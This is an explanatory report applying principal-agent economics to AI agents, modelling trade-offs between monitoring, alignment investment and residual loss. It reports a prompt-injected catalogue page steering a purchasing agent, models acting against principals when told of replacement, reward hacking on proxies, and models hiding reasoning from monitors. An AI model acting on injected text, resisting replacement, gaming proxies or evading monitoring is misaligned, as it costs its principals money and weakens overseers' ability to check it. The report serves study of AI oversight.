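# Monitoring, alignment investment and residual loss in principal-agent models of AI agents

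## Agency costs, from company managers to AI agents

The principal–agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not act as the principal would wish. Economists developed the theory for shareholders and managers, employers and staff, and clients and contractors. They and computer scientists now apply it to AI agents, which are software systems, mostly built around a language model, that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Whoever delegates work to such a system can pay to monitor it, pay to align it better with their goals before using it, or accept the loss that remains. Researchers use formal models of this choice to study how much to spend on monitoring and alignment, and whether spending on one makes the other more or less worthwhile.

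### The three parts of agency cost

A homeowner hires a roofer. From the street, a roof with cheap underlay looks just like one with good underlay, and the difference shows only in a storm some years later. The roofer saves money by using the cheap kind. The owner can pay a surveyor to climb up and look, and the roofer can offer a ten-year guarantee to win the job. Even so, the roofer will probably skimp in a few places where nobody notices.

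*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave these costs the names that economists still use. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party hires another to do a job and delegates some of the decisions to it. Agency cost is the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (anything the agent pays for to reassure the principal, such as a guarantee), and the residual loss, which is the money value of the remaining gap between what the agent does and what would serve the principal best. Suppose the owner of a house pays a surveyor 300 to check a roofer's work, the roofer spends 200 on a guarantee and adds it to the bill, and unnoticed shortcuts cost the owner 400 over the life of the roof. The agency cost is 900. A second survey would cost another 300 and save perhaps 100 of the 400, so a sensible owner would not pay for one.

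In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling specify that they measure residual loss after both sides have chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding. A positive residual loss therefore does not prove carelessness, since eliminating it may cost more than it is worth.

Jensen and Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" is mainly about companies. It opens with Adam Smith's complaint that directors who manage other people's money cannot be expected to watch over it as they would their own. But Jensen and Meckling insist that the problem is general, and find it in universities, cooperatives, government bureaus and even the co-authoring of their paper.

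### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Monitoring is the agency cost that carries over most easily to AI agents. The principal, or another program acting for the principal, reads logs of the agent's actions, checks samples of its output, or audits it periodically. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists traces, explanations, constraints and records of permissions as the forms that monitoring and bonding take for AI, and treats "agency loss" as the counterpart of residual loss. It measures that loss against the mandate the principal gave, rather than against success at the task alone. An agent that searches its user's private letters to book a flight oversteps its mandate even if it books the right one.

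The standard way to keep a manager working in the company's interest is to offer rewards that rise with results or to penalize bad ones. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that these incentives work by harnessing self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks, so they may not influence its behavior. Developers could perhaps build self-interest in, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem the incentives are meant to solve.

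AI agents could also be given rewards other than money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes continued tenure, retained memory and reputation as incentives for agents that serve one person over weeks, provided that measurements show the agent's behaviour responds to them. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that rewards for an AI agent can be free and unbounded, because a number in a reward schedule can be raised without spending money.

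The company that supplies the agent also has a financial interest in how it behaves. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that charging by the token (the unit of text in which suppliers bill) can favour wordy answers, while a flat subscription can favour ones that are cheap to produce. As evidence, they cite a decline in the coding tool Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Its creator traced the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as behaviour that raises the supplier's profit. They may be right, but the changes were also meant to make responses faster, which users want too, so the episode is weak evidence about the supplier's motive.

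Bonding changes the most, because an AI agent has no money of its own to stake on a guarantee, as a roofer does. But the agent's developer can shape its dispositions through training data, reward signals, instructions and built-in limits, which a homeowner cannot do with a roofer. *Alignment investment* therefore replaces bonding. It is spending on design and training that brings the agent's behaviour closer to what the principal wants, and either the principal or the supplier may pay for it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen explain that people who delegate a coding job don't intend to review the result line by line, so they would rather have an agent with "internal" alignment than one they must control from outside.

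Agency cost is m + a + L, where m is monitoring, a is alignment investment and L is residual loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976) count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, but here m covers only observing, checking and auditing. Limits built into the agent itself belong to a.

### Why loss remains without self-interest

A manager may prefer leisure, perks or a bigger empire. If an AI agent wants none of these, one might hope that it will abolish agency costs altogether. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, start from the premise that the artificial agent has no interests of its own, and find that its behaviour still diverges from the principal's wishes for three reasons:

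- **Specification gap.** Nobody can write down the whole objective, and the agent pursues the written one. Told to resolve support tickets quickly, it closes them unresolved.
- **Information gap.** The agent acts on inputs that the principal never sees and would have rejected.
- **Hidden action.** The principal sees outcomes but not the steps and reasoning that led to them, unless somebody kept a record.

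Their example is a purchasing agent at a manufacturer, with authority to reorder supplies up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from the remaining vendor at 20 per cent above the market price, forty times before the monthly review. If every order had been at the limit, the firm would have paid two million rupees for goods worth about 1.67 million.

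The case shows how the three gaps can have different effects. The poisoned page, an information gap, caused the first bad order. A specification gap let that order through, since the agent had no instruction to distrust text of that kind. Hidden action didn't cause the first bad order, but it allowed thirty-nine more to follow. Alignment investment aims to prevent the first, while monitoring more often than once a month aims to prevent the rest.

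*Governing AI Agents* adds incompetence as a source of agency costs. The problem with human agents is typically motivation, whereas AI systems often fail because a task is unlike anything in their training. If an AI customer-service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case, better training and closer checking might help, but bonuses would not, because the error does not come from disloyalty.

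The premise that AI agents have no interests is open to dispute. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite experiments in which language models, told in a simulation that they were about to be replaced, acted against the people they worked for. They conclude that models can acquire goals that no one gave them, such as self-preservation. The sum m + a + L measures the cost of the divergence between agent and principal whatever its cause, so using it does not require settling how far AI agents resemble the agents of economic theory.

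### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Contract law has long faced a problem similar to the specification gap. Suppose two people agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The agreement looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use this example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* to introduce the *complete contingent contract*. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly by fixing its reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can write one. They argue that a reward function, the formula that scores what an AI system does during training, falls short in the same way and for much the same reasons.

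People who draft contracts fail to think of every contingency, and so do people who design rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Drafting contracts and designing rewards both take effort, so lawyers and engineers stop at some point. Courts can't enforce terms on some matters because they are too vague or too hard to verify, and engineers know of no method for training a system to pursue some goals. Parties to a contract also sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, much as a developer may release a system and plan to revise its rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

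Contracts between people can leave things out and still work because legal and social consequences outside the contract also guide behaviour. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk round a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase and will knock it over.

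Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a difference between employees and AI systems. Employees arrive with interests of their own, which the contract has to counter, and any gap in it leaves them room to act on those interests. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so their goals should in principle match. Conflict arises when the stated reward departs from what the designer meant, because the system then does well by its own measure at the human's expense. Economists' clean solution for human agents is to sell them the firm, so that they collect all the returns and have every reason to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it the true human utility function, which is the alignment problem itself.

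The robot and the boat date from a time when reward functions were short and written by hand. Language models acquire their behaviour in stages, first by learning to predict text, then from human ratings or written principles, then from instructions that users often cannot see. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think reward specification is still an unavoidably incomplete contract, despite all the text about human norms that these models learn from, and so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a model that researchers had trained only to write insecure code, which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, because a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Hadfield and Koh also say that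 people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. This is compatible with their uncertainty about what the models are optimizing if alignment investment changes the agent's goals but leaves the principal unsure what those goals now are.

### Terms the models share

*Moral hazard* is the problem that arises when the principal sees results but not the actions behind them. *Information rent* is what an agent earns above its costs because the principal cannot see what the agent knows or does. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates both with an agent that has three options. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and brings the principal 7 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4. High effort costs the agent 2 and brings the principal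 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise, for an average of 6.

High effort produces the largest surplus, 6 − 2 = 4. A principal who could see the effort would pay 2 for it and keep 4. One who cannot see it and pays a flat 2 keeps nothing, because the agent does best by idling, a problem known as moral hazard. The best remedy is a bonus paid only when the result is 7. Moving from moderate to high effort adds 1/3 to the chance of a 7 and costs the agent 1 more, so the bonus must be at least 3. (At exactly 3 the agent is indifferent, and the model assumes it does what the principal prefers.) The agent earns 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 on average for work that costs 2. The extra 0.5 is the information rent, and the principal keeps 3.5.

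When the worker is software, any such rent goes to the supplier. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats the supplier as the agent and its choice between a cheap and an expensive model as the hidden action. If the customer pays for an inspection that reveals this choice, the moral hazard disappears and the supplier's surplus shrinks towards zero.

*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of spending reduces the loss by less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwatched agent causes a loss of 100 a week, and that one, two and three hours of review reduce this to 60, 40 and 30. The first hour saves 40, the second 20 and the third 10. If an hour costs 15, the principal should stop after two, when review and the remaining loss total 30 + 40 = 70, compared with 75 for one hour or three. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a bound that Gordon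 and Loeb derived in 2002 for spending on information security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. Applying the bound requires knowing the expected loss, but Darapaneni and colleagues concede that no one has yet measured the harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment.

Two investments are *substitutes* if more of one lowers the value of adding to the other, and *complements* if more of one raises it. The figures below, also invented, show the loss that remains in each case.

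| | Neither | Monitoring only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Complements | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 |

In the first row, reviewers catch many of the same errors that training would have removed, so alignment saves 40 without monitoring but only 20 with it. In the second row, developers use records of the agent's failures to see what to train away, so alignment saves 10 without monitoring and 40 with it.

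For investments that vary smoothly, write the loss as L(m, a). The sign of its cross-partial derivative settles the matter:

- ∂²L/∂m∂a > 0: monitoring and alignment investment are substitutes.
- ∂²L/∂m∂a < 0: they are complements.

Because L is a loss, ∂L/∂a is negative when alignment helps. A positive cross-partial moves this derivative towards zero as m grows, so alignment helps less. A rough check from the table is to start with the loss with both investments, subtract the two losses with only one, and add the loss with neither. This gives 40 − 60 − 60 + 100 = 20 for the first row and 50 − 90 − 90 + 100 = −30 for the second.

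The same pair may be complements at low levels of spending and substitutes at high ones. The classification also depends on what a paper compares. For example, Bergemann and colleagues describe an AI system's average alignment and the designer's certainty about it as "substitutes in the instrument, but complements in value".

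## A basic model of the choice between monitoring and alignment

When the price of monitoring or alignment investment changes, the principal's best response depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. A simple model with two quantities and one total cost shows how. The model, its loss functions and its figures are illustrations made for this report.

### What the principal minimises

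The principal chooses an amount of alignment investment, a, and an amount of monitoring, m. In the sum m + a + L both were amounts of money. Here they are quantities, such as rounds of extra training or hours of log review, and each has a price. One unit of alignment investment costs c_a and one unit of monitoring costs c_m. The principal minimises

c_a·a + c_m·m + L(a, m)

where L(a, m) is the residual loss. If the cheapest combination includes some of each, two first-order conditions hold there:

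- −∂L/∂a = c_a
- −∂L/∂m = c_m

The left side of the first condition is the loss that one more small unit of alignment investment would prevent, and the right side is the cost of that unit. The principal keeps investing while the next unit prevents more loss than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. The second condition applies the same rule to monitoring. If even the first unit of monitoring prevents less loss than it costs, the principal does no monitoring, and the condition becomes the inequality −∂L/∂m ≤ c_m at m = 0.

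A firm should invest in monitoring and alignment until the last dollar spent on each prevents one dollar of loss. It should move money from training to log review if the last dollar of review prevents three dollars of loss and the last dollar of training prevents fifty cents. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies the same reasoning to dividing a monitoring budget. A code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one, so review should go where it improves quality most.

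Using the rule requires at least a rough estimate of the slope of L. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) estimates something close to it from the event log of a business process, before anyone has deployed an agent. A gate determines which steps the agent may take alone and which go to a person. Stricter gates raise both the share of cases that finish safely and the number of human interventions per case. The slope of the curve relating these two quantities is the return to monitoring for one particular agent. It doesn't show how that return would change if the agent were better aligned, which is the cross-partial ∂²L/∂m∂a.

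The first-order conditions can also hold at combinations of investments that do not minimize total cost. Diminishing returns make ∂²L/∂a² and ∂²L/∂m² positive, but that alone does not guarantee a minimum with both investments. When unit costs are constant, a sufficient condition is that the product of these two derivatives exceeds the square of the cross-partial everywhere. Roughly, this means that each investment affects its own returns more than it affects the other's. The three cases below differ mainly in whether they meet this condition.

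### A fall in the price of monitoring

For example, suppose the residual loss is L = 1000/((1 + a)(1 + m)), where a is investment in alignment and m is investment in monitoring. An agent with neither investment causes a loss of 1000. The first unit of either investment halves the loss, and a second unit of the same investment removes a third of what is left.

Since −∂L/∂a = L/(1 + a), the first condition becomes L = c_a(1 + a), and the second likewise becomes L = c_m(1 + m). Multiplying these two equations and substituting 1000/L for (1 + a)(1 + m) gives L³ = 1000·c_a·c_m. If both unit costs are 1, residual loss is 10, a = m = 9, and spending plus residual loss is 9 + 9 + 10 = 28.

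Now suppose the cost of monitoring falls by a factor of eight, perhaps because software condenses logs that people used to read in full. Then L³ = 125 and residual loss is 5. The table shows this case and two others, all with c_a = 1.

| Unit cost of monitoring | m | Spending on monitoring | a | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 51 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 1/8 | 39 | 4.875 | 4 | 5 | 13.875 |
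| 1/64 | 159 | 2.48 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.48 |

When the unit cost of monitoring falls from 1 to 1/8, the amount of monitoring more than quadruples, but spending on it falls by almost half. Alignment investment also falls, from 9 to 4, although its price has not changed.

If a stayed at 9, the principal would raise m to about 27 and residual loss would drop to about 3.5. But the last unit of alignment investment would then prevent a loss of only about 0.35 while costing 1, so the principal invests less in alignment. A less aligned agent leaves more for reviewers to catch, so m rises further, to 39. Residual loss settles at 5, which is lower than 10 but higher than the 3.5 it would reach with a fixed at 9.

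After the price cut, the principal is better off overall but depends more on the monitoring. If the monitoring failed completely, the loss would be 1000/5 = 200, compared with 1000/10 = 100 at the old prices.

The direction of the change in a does not depend on these particular numbers. Differentiating both first-order conditions shows that, at any minimum that passes the test above, da/dc_m has the same sign as the cross-partial. Cheaper monitoring therefore lowers alignment investment if the two are substitutes and raises it if they are complements, and it always increases monitoring.

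Spending on monitoring is less predictable. In this example, the principal buys no monitoring when its unit cost is above about 32. As the unit cost falls below that, spending rises to a peak of about 12, at a unit cost of about 6, and then declines. A small monitoring budget can therefore mean either that the principal monitors very little or that monitoring is very cheap. An essay written with Tore Ellingsen in Allgulin's *Supervision and Monetary Incentives* (1999) finds a similar rise and fall in a model of supervisors and workers. Allgulin criticises labour economists for using the number of supervisors per worker to measure how accurately a firm monitors, since a firm may employ many supervisors because its work is hard to monitor.

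We can read this loss function as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it causes. For the overpaying purchasing agent, training lowers the probability and frequent review limits the damage. Whenever alignment investment reduces only the probability and monitoring reduces only the damage, the two are substitutes, because limiting the damage is worth less when accidents are rarer.

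Insurance economists similarly distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, recalls Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 result that buying insurance substitutes for self-insurance but can complement self-protection. A principal who insures against an agent's mistakes might therefore cut back on review but spend more on training.

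### Diminishing returns without a mix

Diminishing returns to monitoring and alignment investment don't always lead the principal to buy some of each. One example is L = 1000·exp(−a − m), with c_a = 1 and c_m = 0.5. The first unit of monitoring saves 632, the second 233 and the third 86, and returns to alignment investment diminish in the same way.

The principal nevertheless invests only in monitoring. Setting 1000·exp(−m) = 0.5 gives m ≈ 7.6, with a residual loss of 0.5 and a total cost, including monitoring, of about 4.3. At that point, each unit of alignment investment would cost 1 and prevent a loss of at most 0.5.

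This is because the loss depends only on the sum a + m. Whatever the principal has already bought, one more unit of monitoring reduces the loss by exactly as much as one more unit of alignment investment, so the principal chooses between them on price alone. Buying monitoring lowers the returns to further monitoring and to alignment investment by the same amount. The product of the two second derivatives therefore equals the square of the cross-partial, and this loss function narrowly fails the test. The choice is also very sensitive to price. If c_m rose from 0.99 to 1.01, the principal would drop all 6.9 units of monitoring and buy 6.9 units of alignment investment instead.

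Both loss functions so far describe two independent filters. Some share of errors survives training, some share of those survives review, and the errors that survive both cause the harm. The functions differ in how fast each filter improves. With 1/(1 + m), the first unit removes half of the remaining loss and the tenth removes only an eleventh. With exp(−m), every unit removes 63 per cent of the remaining loss. At constant prices, it is therefore worth paying for both layers of defence only if the *percentage* that each extra unit removes shrinks.

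The principal can again choose a mix of monitoring and alignment investment if the unit cost of monitoring rises. This cost may rise because the first hours of review go to people who know the system well and later hours go to people who have to learn it. Suppose the next unit of monitoring costs 0.5 + 0.1m. At m = 5 that cost reaches 1, the price of alignment investment, while the loss is still about 6.7. The principal then buys about 1.9 units of alignment investment, which brings the loss down to 1. If the cost rose too slowly, for example at 0.5 + 0.05m, the principal would stop at about 7.1 units of monitoring, before the unit cost reached 1, and would still buy no alignment investment.

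In the model in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a firm's AI agent can divert computing capacity from useful work to chasing a proxy, such as a test score. The owner can pay for verification, for example hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that doesn't do what it should. Verification at intensity m multiplies the agent's weight on the proxy by exp(−m) and costs an amount proportional to m². The first small amount costs close to nothing, so the owner always buys some if the agent diverts any capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, the owner chooses m ≈ 0.81, which cuts the weight on the proxy by more than half, but the agent still diverts about 37 per cent of its capacity.

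Pinter's verification belongs partly to m and partly to a, because it is a form of checking that works by changing what the agent has reason to do. The owner in Pinter's model can also install less AI capacity, an option the basic model leaves out by fixing the loss at stake at 1000. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a related choice, in which giving an agent wider rights to act lowers the cost of review but raises the residual loss.

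*AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Heller, 2026), a tutorial with code, compares monitoring, incentive pay and a combination of the two as an agent becomes more capable. In the printed results, monitoring narrowly leads at the lowest of five capability levels, with a profit of 75 against 74, and incentive pay leads at the other four. The combination never comes first, although Heller writes that it "dominates" over most of the range. The ranking is not evidence about real systems, because Heller assumes how fast monitoring costs grow with capability.

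### When checking depends on honest records

In some settings neither investment is much use alone. Suppose that reviewers work from the records an agent keeps, and that a badly aligned agent keeps misleading ones. Let a and m run from 0 to 1, where a is the chance that the records are honest and m is the share of the work that reviewers check. Checking prevents harm only when the records are honest, so

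L = H(1 − a·m)

where H is the loss with neither investment. Here ∂²L/∂m∂a = −H, so the two are complements. Let the costs be quadratic, (c/2)(a² + m²). The total then rearranges to

H + (c/2)(a − m)² + (c − H)·a·m

The middle term penalises unequal amounts, so the principal does best with a = m. If c is below H, the last term is negative and grows in magnitude with a·m, so the principal buys as much of both as possible. If c is above H, the principal buys neither.

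With H = 1000 and c = 900, the total cost is 1000 with no monitoring or alignment, 975 with half of each, and 900 with all of both. With c = 1100, these totals are 1000, 1025 and 1100.

This case also shows that first-order conditions can hold at a point that isn't optimal. Both hold exactly at a = m = 0, because a first small amount of either investment costs almost nothing and prevents nothing. Yet with c = 900 the principal could save 100 by buying both in full. A firm that tried full monitoring alone would spend 450 and still lose 1000, and full alignment investment alone would do equally badly. A firm that tried each separately would therefore abandon both, even though buying them together would save money.

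A fall in the price of monitoring now increases alignment investment instead of reducing it. Suppose the cost coefficients are 1600 for alignment and 900 for monitoring, with H still at 1000. The principal invests only if the product of the coefficients is below H², and 1600 × 900 is above it, so the principal invests in neither. If the monitoring coefficient falls to 600, the principal checks everything and raises a from 0 to 0.625. The total cost is then 300 for monitoring, 312.5 for alignment and 375 in residual loss, or 987.5, slightly less than the 1000 cost of doing nothing.

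The all-or-nothing answer depends on the benefit and the cost both growing with the square of the amounts invested. If the cost were instead (c/4)(a⁴ + m⁴), a principal with c = 2000 and H = 1000 would buy about 0.71 each of alignment and monitoring. The two would still be complements, but the sudden jump would disappear.

Several writers on AI describe links between monitoring and alignment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal can monitor an AI agent only if the agent's design lets the principal observe and understand what it is doing, and warns that a deceptive agent could make reliable monitoring impossible. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment depends on continued oversight. It needs maintenance, and it decays exponentially if people abandon oversight while a gap remains between what agents can do and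 what people can verify.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) disputes the view that better alignment will make human oversight obsolete, which treats alignment and oversight as substitutes. It argues that training on human ratings is only as good as the raters. If people who work with AI agents become less attentive, their ratings will reward systems that make them less attentive still. This mechanism is plausible, but like the other two, it is an argument about the sign of the cross-partial, not a measurement of it. The sign may well differ between tasks. A program that recomputes an invoice total doesn't depend on the agent keeping honest records, but a reviewer who asks why the agent chose a supplier probably does.

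### Older models of supervision and incentives

Economists studied pairs of instruments like these long before AI agents existed. In *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), the state chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching an offender, and how severely to punish those it convicts. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics explains that the aim is to minimise society's total loss, which leaves an optimal amount of crime above zero. This remaining crime is the counterpart of residual loss.

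Becker's problem can also have an extreme solution. To an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a 10 per cent chance of a 1,000 fine is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of a 10,000 fine. If raising a fine costs nothing, the state should catch few people and fine them heavily. This resembles the exponential case, where two instruments affect the same quantity and it is best to rely on the cheaper one. The state has more reason to invest in detection if offenders can't pay large fines, if innocent people might be punished, or if offenders fear certain punishment more than severe punishment.

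*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to AI training, where a second model audits the first and also learns from rewards. Suppose the first model gains 1 by misbehaving and receives a penalty of 4 if caught. It is indifferent between misbehaving and behaving when the auditor checks 25 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 8, that rate falls to 12.5 per cent. In equilibrium, the rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, so doubling the penalty halves the rate of auditing but does not change the rate of misbehaviour.

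The equilibrium is not stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, their method reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52 per cent. The basic model avoids this problem by assuming that the principal chooses m and keeps it fixed.

Labour economics has a more closely related model, in which an employer chooses both supervision and pay. In 1984 Shapiro and Stiglitz treated the two as substitutes, because a worker whom the employer rarely checks must be paid enough to fear losing the job. Allgulin and Ellingsen show that this relationship depends on assuming that workers either work or shirk, with no levels of effort in between.

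Better monitoring lowers the wage needed to get a given effort, but it can raise the wage a firm chooses to pay when the firm also sets the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort e is worth 10e to the firm and costs the worker e²/2. The firm observes effort with probability p, and pays the wage w unless it catches the worker doing less than agreed, in which case it pays nothing. The worker complies if p·w is at least e²/2. To get an effort of 5, the firm must pay 25 when p = 0.5 but only about 15.6 when p = 0.8. If the firm can also choose how much effort to ask for, its best choice is an effort of 5 at a wage of 25 when p = 0.5, and an effort of 8 at a wage of 40 when p = 0.8.

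Allgulin calls the fall from 25 to 15.6 the substitution effect and the rise from 15.6 to 40 the scale effect. In his 1999 thesis, the scale effect is larger under fairly mild assumptions. The published version, *Monitoring and Pay* (Allgulin and Ellingsen, 2002), sets out conditions under which either effect can be larger. *Monitoring versus incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2001) finds that a principal responds to costlier monitoring by monitoring less and strengthening incentives, which agrees with the substitution effect. It also finds cases in which the cheapest way to get more effort is to weaken incentives and monitor much more precisely.

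The basic model has no scale effect because it fixes the loss at stake at 1000. This is probably its least realistic feature, since a firm that can check its agent more cheaply will tend to give it more to do. In the first worked case, suppose the firm responds to the eightfold fall in the price of monitoring by delegating eight times as much work, which raises the loss at stake to 8000. Residual loss is then 10, m is 79, and a is 9, as it was before the price fell. If the firm delegates more than that, cheaper monitoring increases alignment investment, even though the two are still substitutes for any fixed amount of work.

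Evidence from workplaces doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Allgulin discusses two studies that he considers fair tests, one of hospital nurses and one of fast-food restaurants. Both associate closer supervision with lower pay, which he accepts contradicts his model. Dittrich and Kocher's *Monitoring and Pay* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose monitoring and pay together. The differences between treatments broadly matched the prediction that the two are complements. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiment tests whether people follow the model's logic when its assumptions hold, while the field studies test whether real jobs fit those assumptions.

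Pay is an imperfect stand-in for alignment investment because an employer pays wages throughout a job, whereas one round of training can serve many later tasks. A better parallel is *Optimal Monitoring with External Incentives*, which models workers with motives that the firm doesn't provide, such as tips, reputation or satisfaction from working well. When these motives are stronger, the best level of monitoring is lower, but effort and profit are still higher. The basic model behaves similarly if a supplier improves an agent at no charge. In the first worked case with both unit costs at 1, a free increase in a from 9 to 39 would lead the principal to cut m from 9 to 4, and residual loss would still fall from 10 to 5.

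These comparisons all treat monitoring as a single quantity with a cost. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018), the principal decides how finely to sort an agent's performance data into categories, at a cost that depends on how much information the categories carry. The cost of monitoring then depends partly on what data the principal has and what it wants to learn from them.

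## What records and re-runs do to the cost of monitoring

AI agents usually leave more evidence than human agents do. Software can log every tool call (each command, message or database query the agent issues), and the principal can often rerun the same agent on the same job. With good records, the firm whose purchasing agent overpaid after reading a poisoned catalogue page could cheaply search all the agent's orders for overpayment and examine the pages it read. The firm could also repeat the job to see how often the agent overpays, and repeat it without the poisoned page to check that the page was the cause.

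These four uses of evidence affect different parts of the total cost c_a·a + c_m·m + L(a, m):

| Use of evidence | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Cheaper collection | The unit cost of monitoring, c_m, falls |
| Wider coverage | Monitoring can reach a larger share of the loss |
| Re-running an episode unchanged | The principal has a better estimate of L at the current a and m |
| Re-running it with one thing altered | The principal has a better estimate of how L responds to a or m |

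*Observability* (φ in the model) is the share of the agent's relevant behaviour that the principal can see at all, with each piece of behaviour weighted by the loss it could cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a broader notion, monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

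*Replayability* means that a recorded episode can be run again, unchanged or with one thing altered. Re-runs help real principals estimate the function L, which the basic model assumed the principal knows, but they don't make the agent safer by themselves.

### Loss that monitoring cannot reach

The loss function below is another illustration made for this report. Monitoring reduces only the observable share of the loss, while alignment investment reduces all of it:

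L = 1000(1 − φ + φ/(1 + m))/(1 + a)

Suppose φ = 0.9, a unit of alignment investment costs 1, and monitoring is free and unlimited. The principal monitors until the observable part of the loss is practically zero, which leaves L = 100/(1 + a). Minimising a + 100/(1 + a) gives (1 + a)² = 100, so the principal still chooses a = 9 and bears a residual loss of 10. With φ = 1, alignment investment and residual loss both go to zero, because free monitoring can remove the whole loss.

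With free monitoring, the residual loss is √(1000(1 − φ)), where 1 − φ is the unseen share, until that share falls to 0.1 per cent and alignment investment stops being worthwhile. Because the loss varies with the square root of the unseen share, cutting that share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only reduces the loss from 10 to about 3.2.

A blind spot also adds more to the total when monitoring is cheap. If monitoring costs 1 per unit, the total is about 35 with φ = 0.9 and 28 with φ = 1, a difference of 7. If monitoring is free, the totals are 19 and 0.

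For many AI agents, a good part of φ comes from visible reasoning. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers read it to find out what an agent is trying to do. This evidence seems to be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Models can solve harder problems without visible working, and they are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. It remains unclear how often they use this ability in ordinary work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

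In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) identify part of the cause. They report that better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) improves reasoning without written steps, and that later training can give a model more control over the reasoning it does write. They call their two measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated the lack of control as reassuring, but the November findings suggest that this limitation may not last.

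In the example with free monitoring, a fall in φ from 0.99 to 0.9 would raise the best level of alignment investment from about 2 to 9. But the principal can also pay to raise φ. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Such spending makes additional monitoring more valuable, because the loss that one more unit of monitoring prevents is proportional to φ.

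### One record, many checks

Suppose a company bars its agents from emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned, and wants to know whether past jobs broke this new rule. A model could reread every stored log, but it would have to do so again for the next rule. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., October 2026) tested a method that avoids this rereading. A "writer" model reads each log once, without being given any of the rules, and produces a *ledger*, a factual account of what the agent did. A "reader" model then checks each new rule against the ledger alone.

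The experiment used 900 logs from three public benchmarks. Of these, 300 came from SHADE-Arena, where the agent carried out a hidden side task in half of the cases, and 600 came from simulated customer service. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote the ledgers and read them. The narrative ledger, which worked best, had a target length of about 1,100 tokens. Scripts determined from the logs which rules each agent had broken, so the answer key did not depend on any model's judgment.

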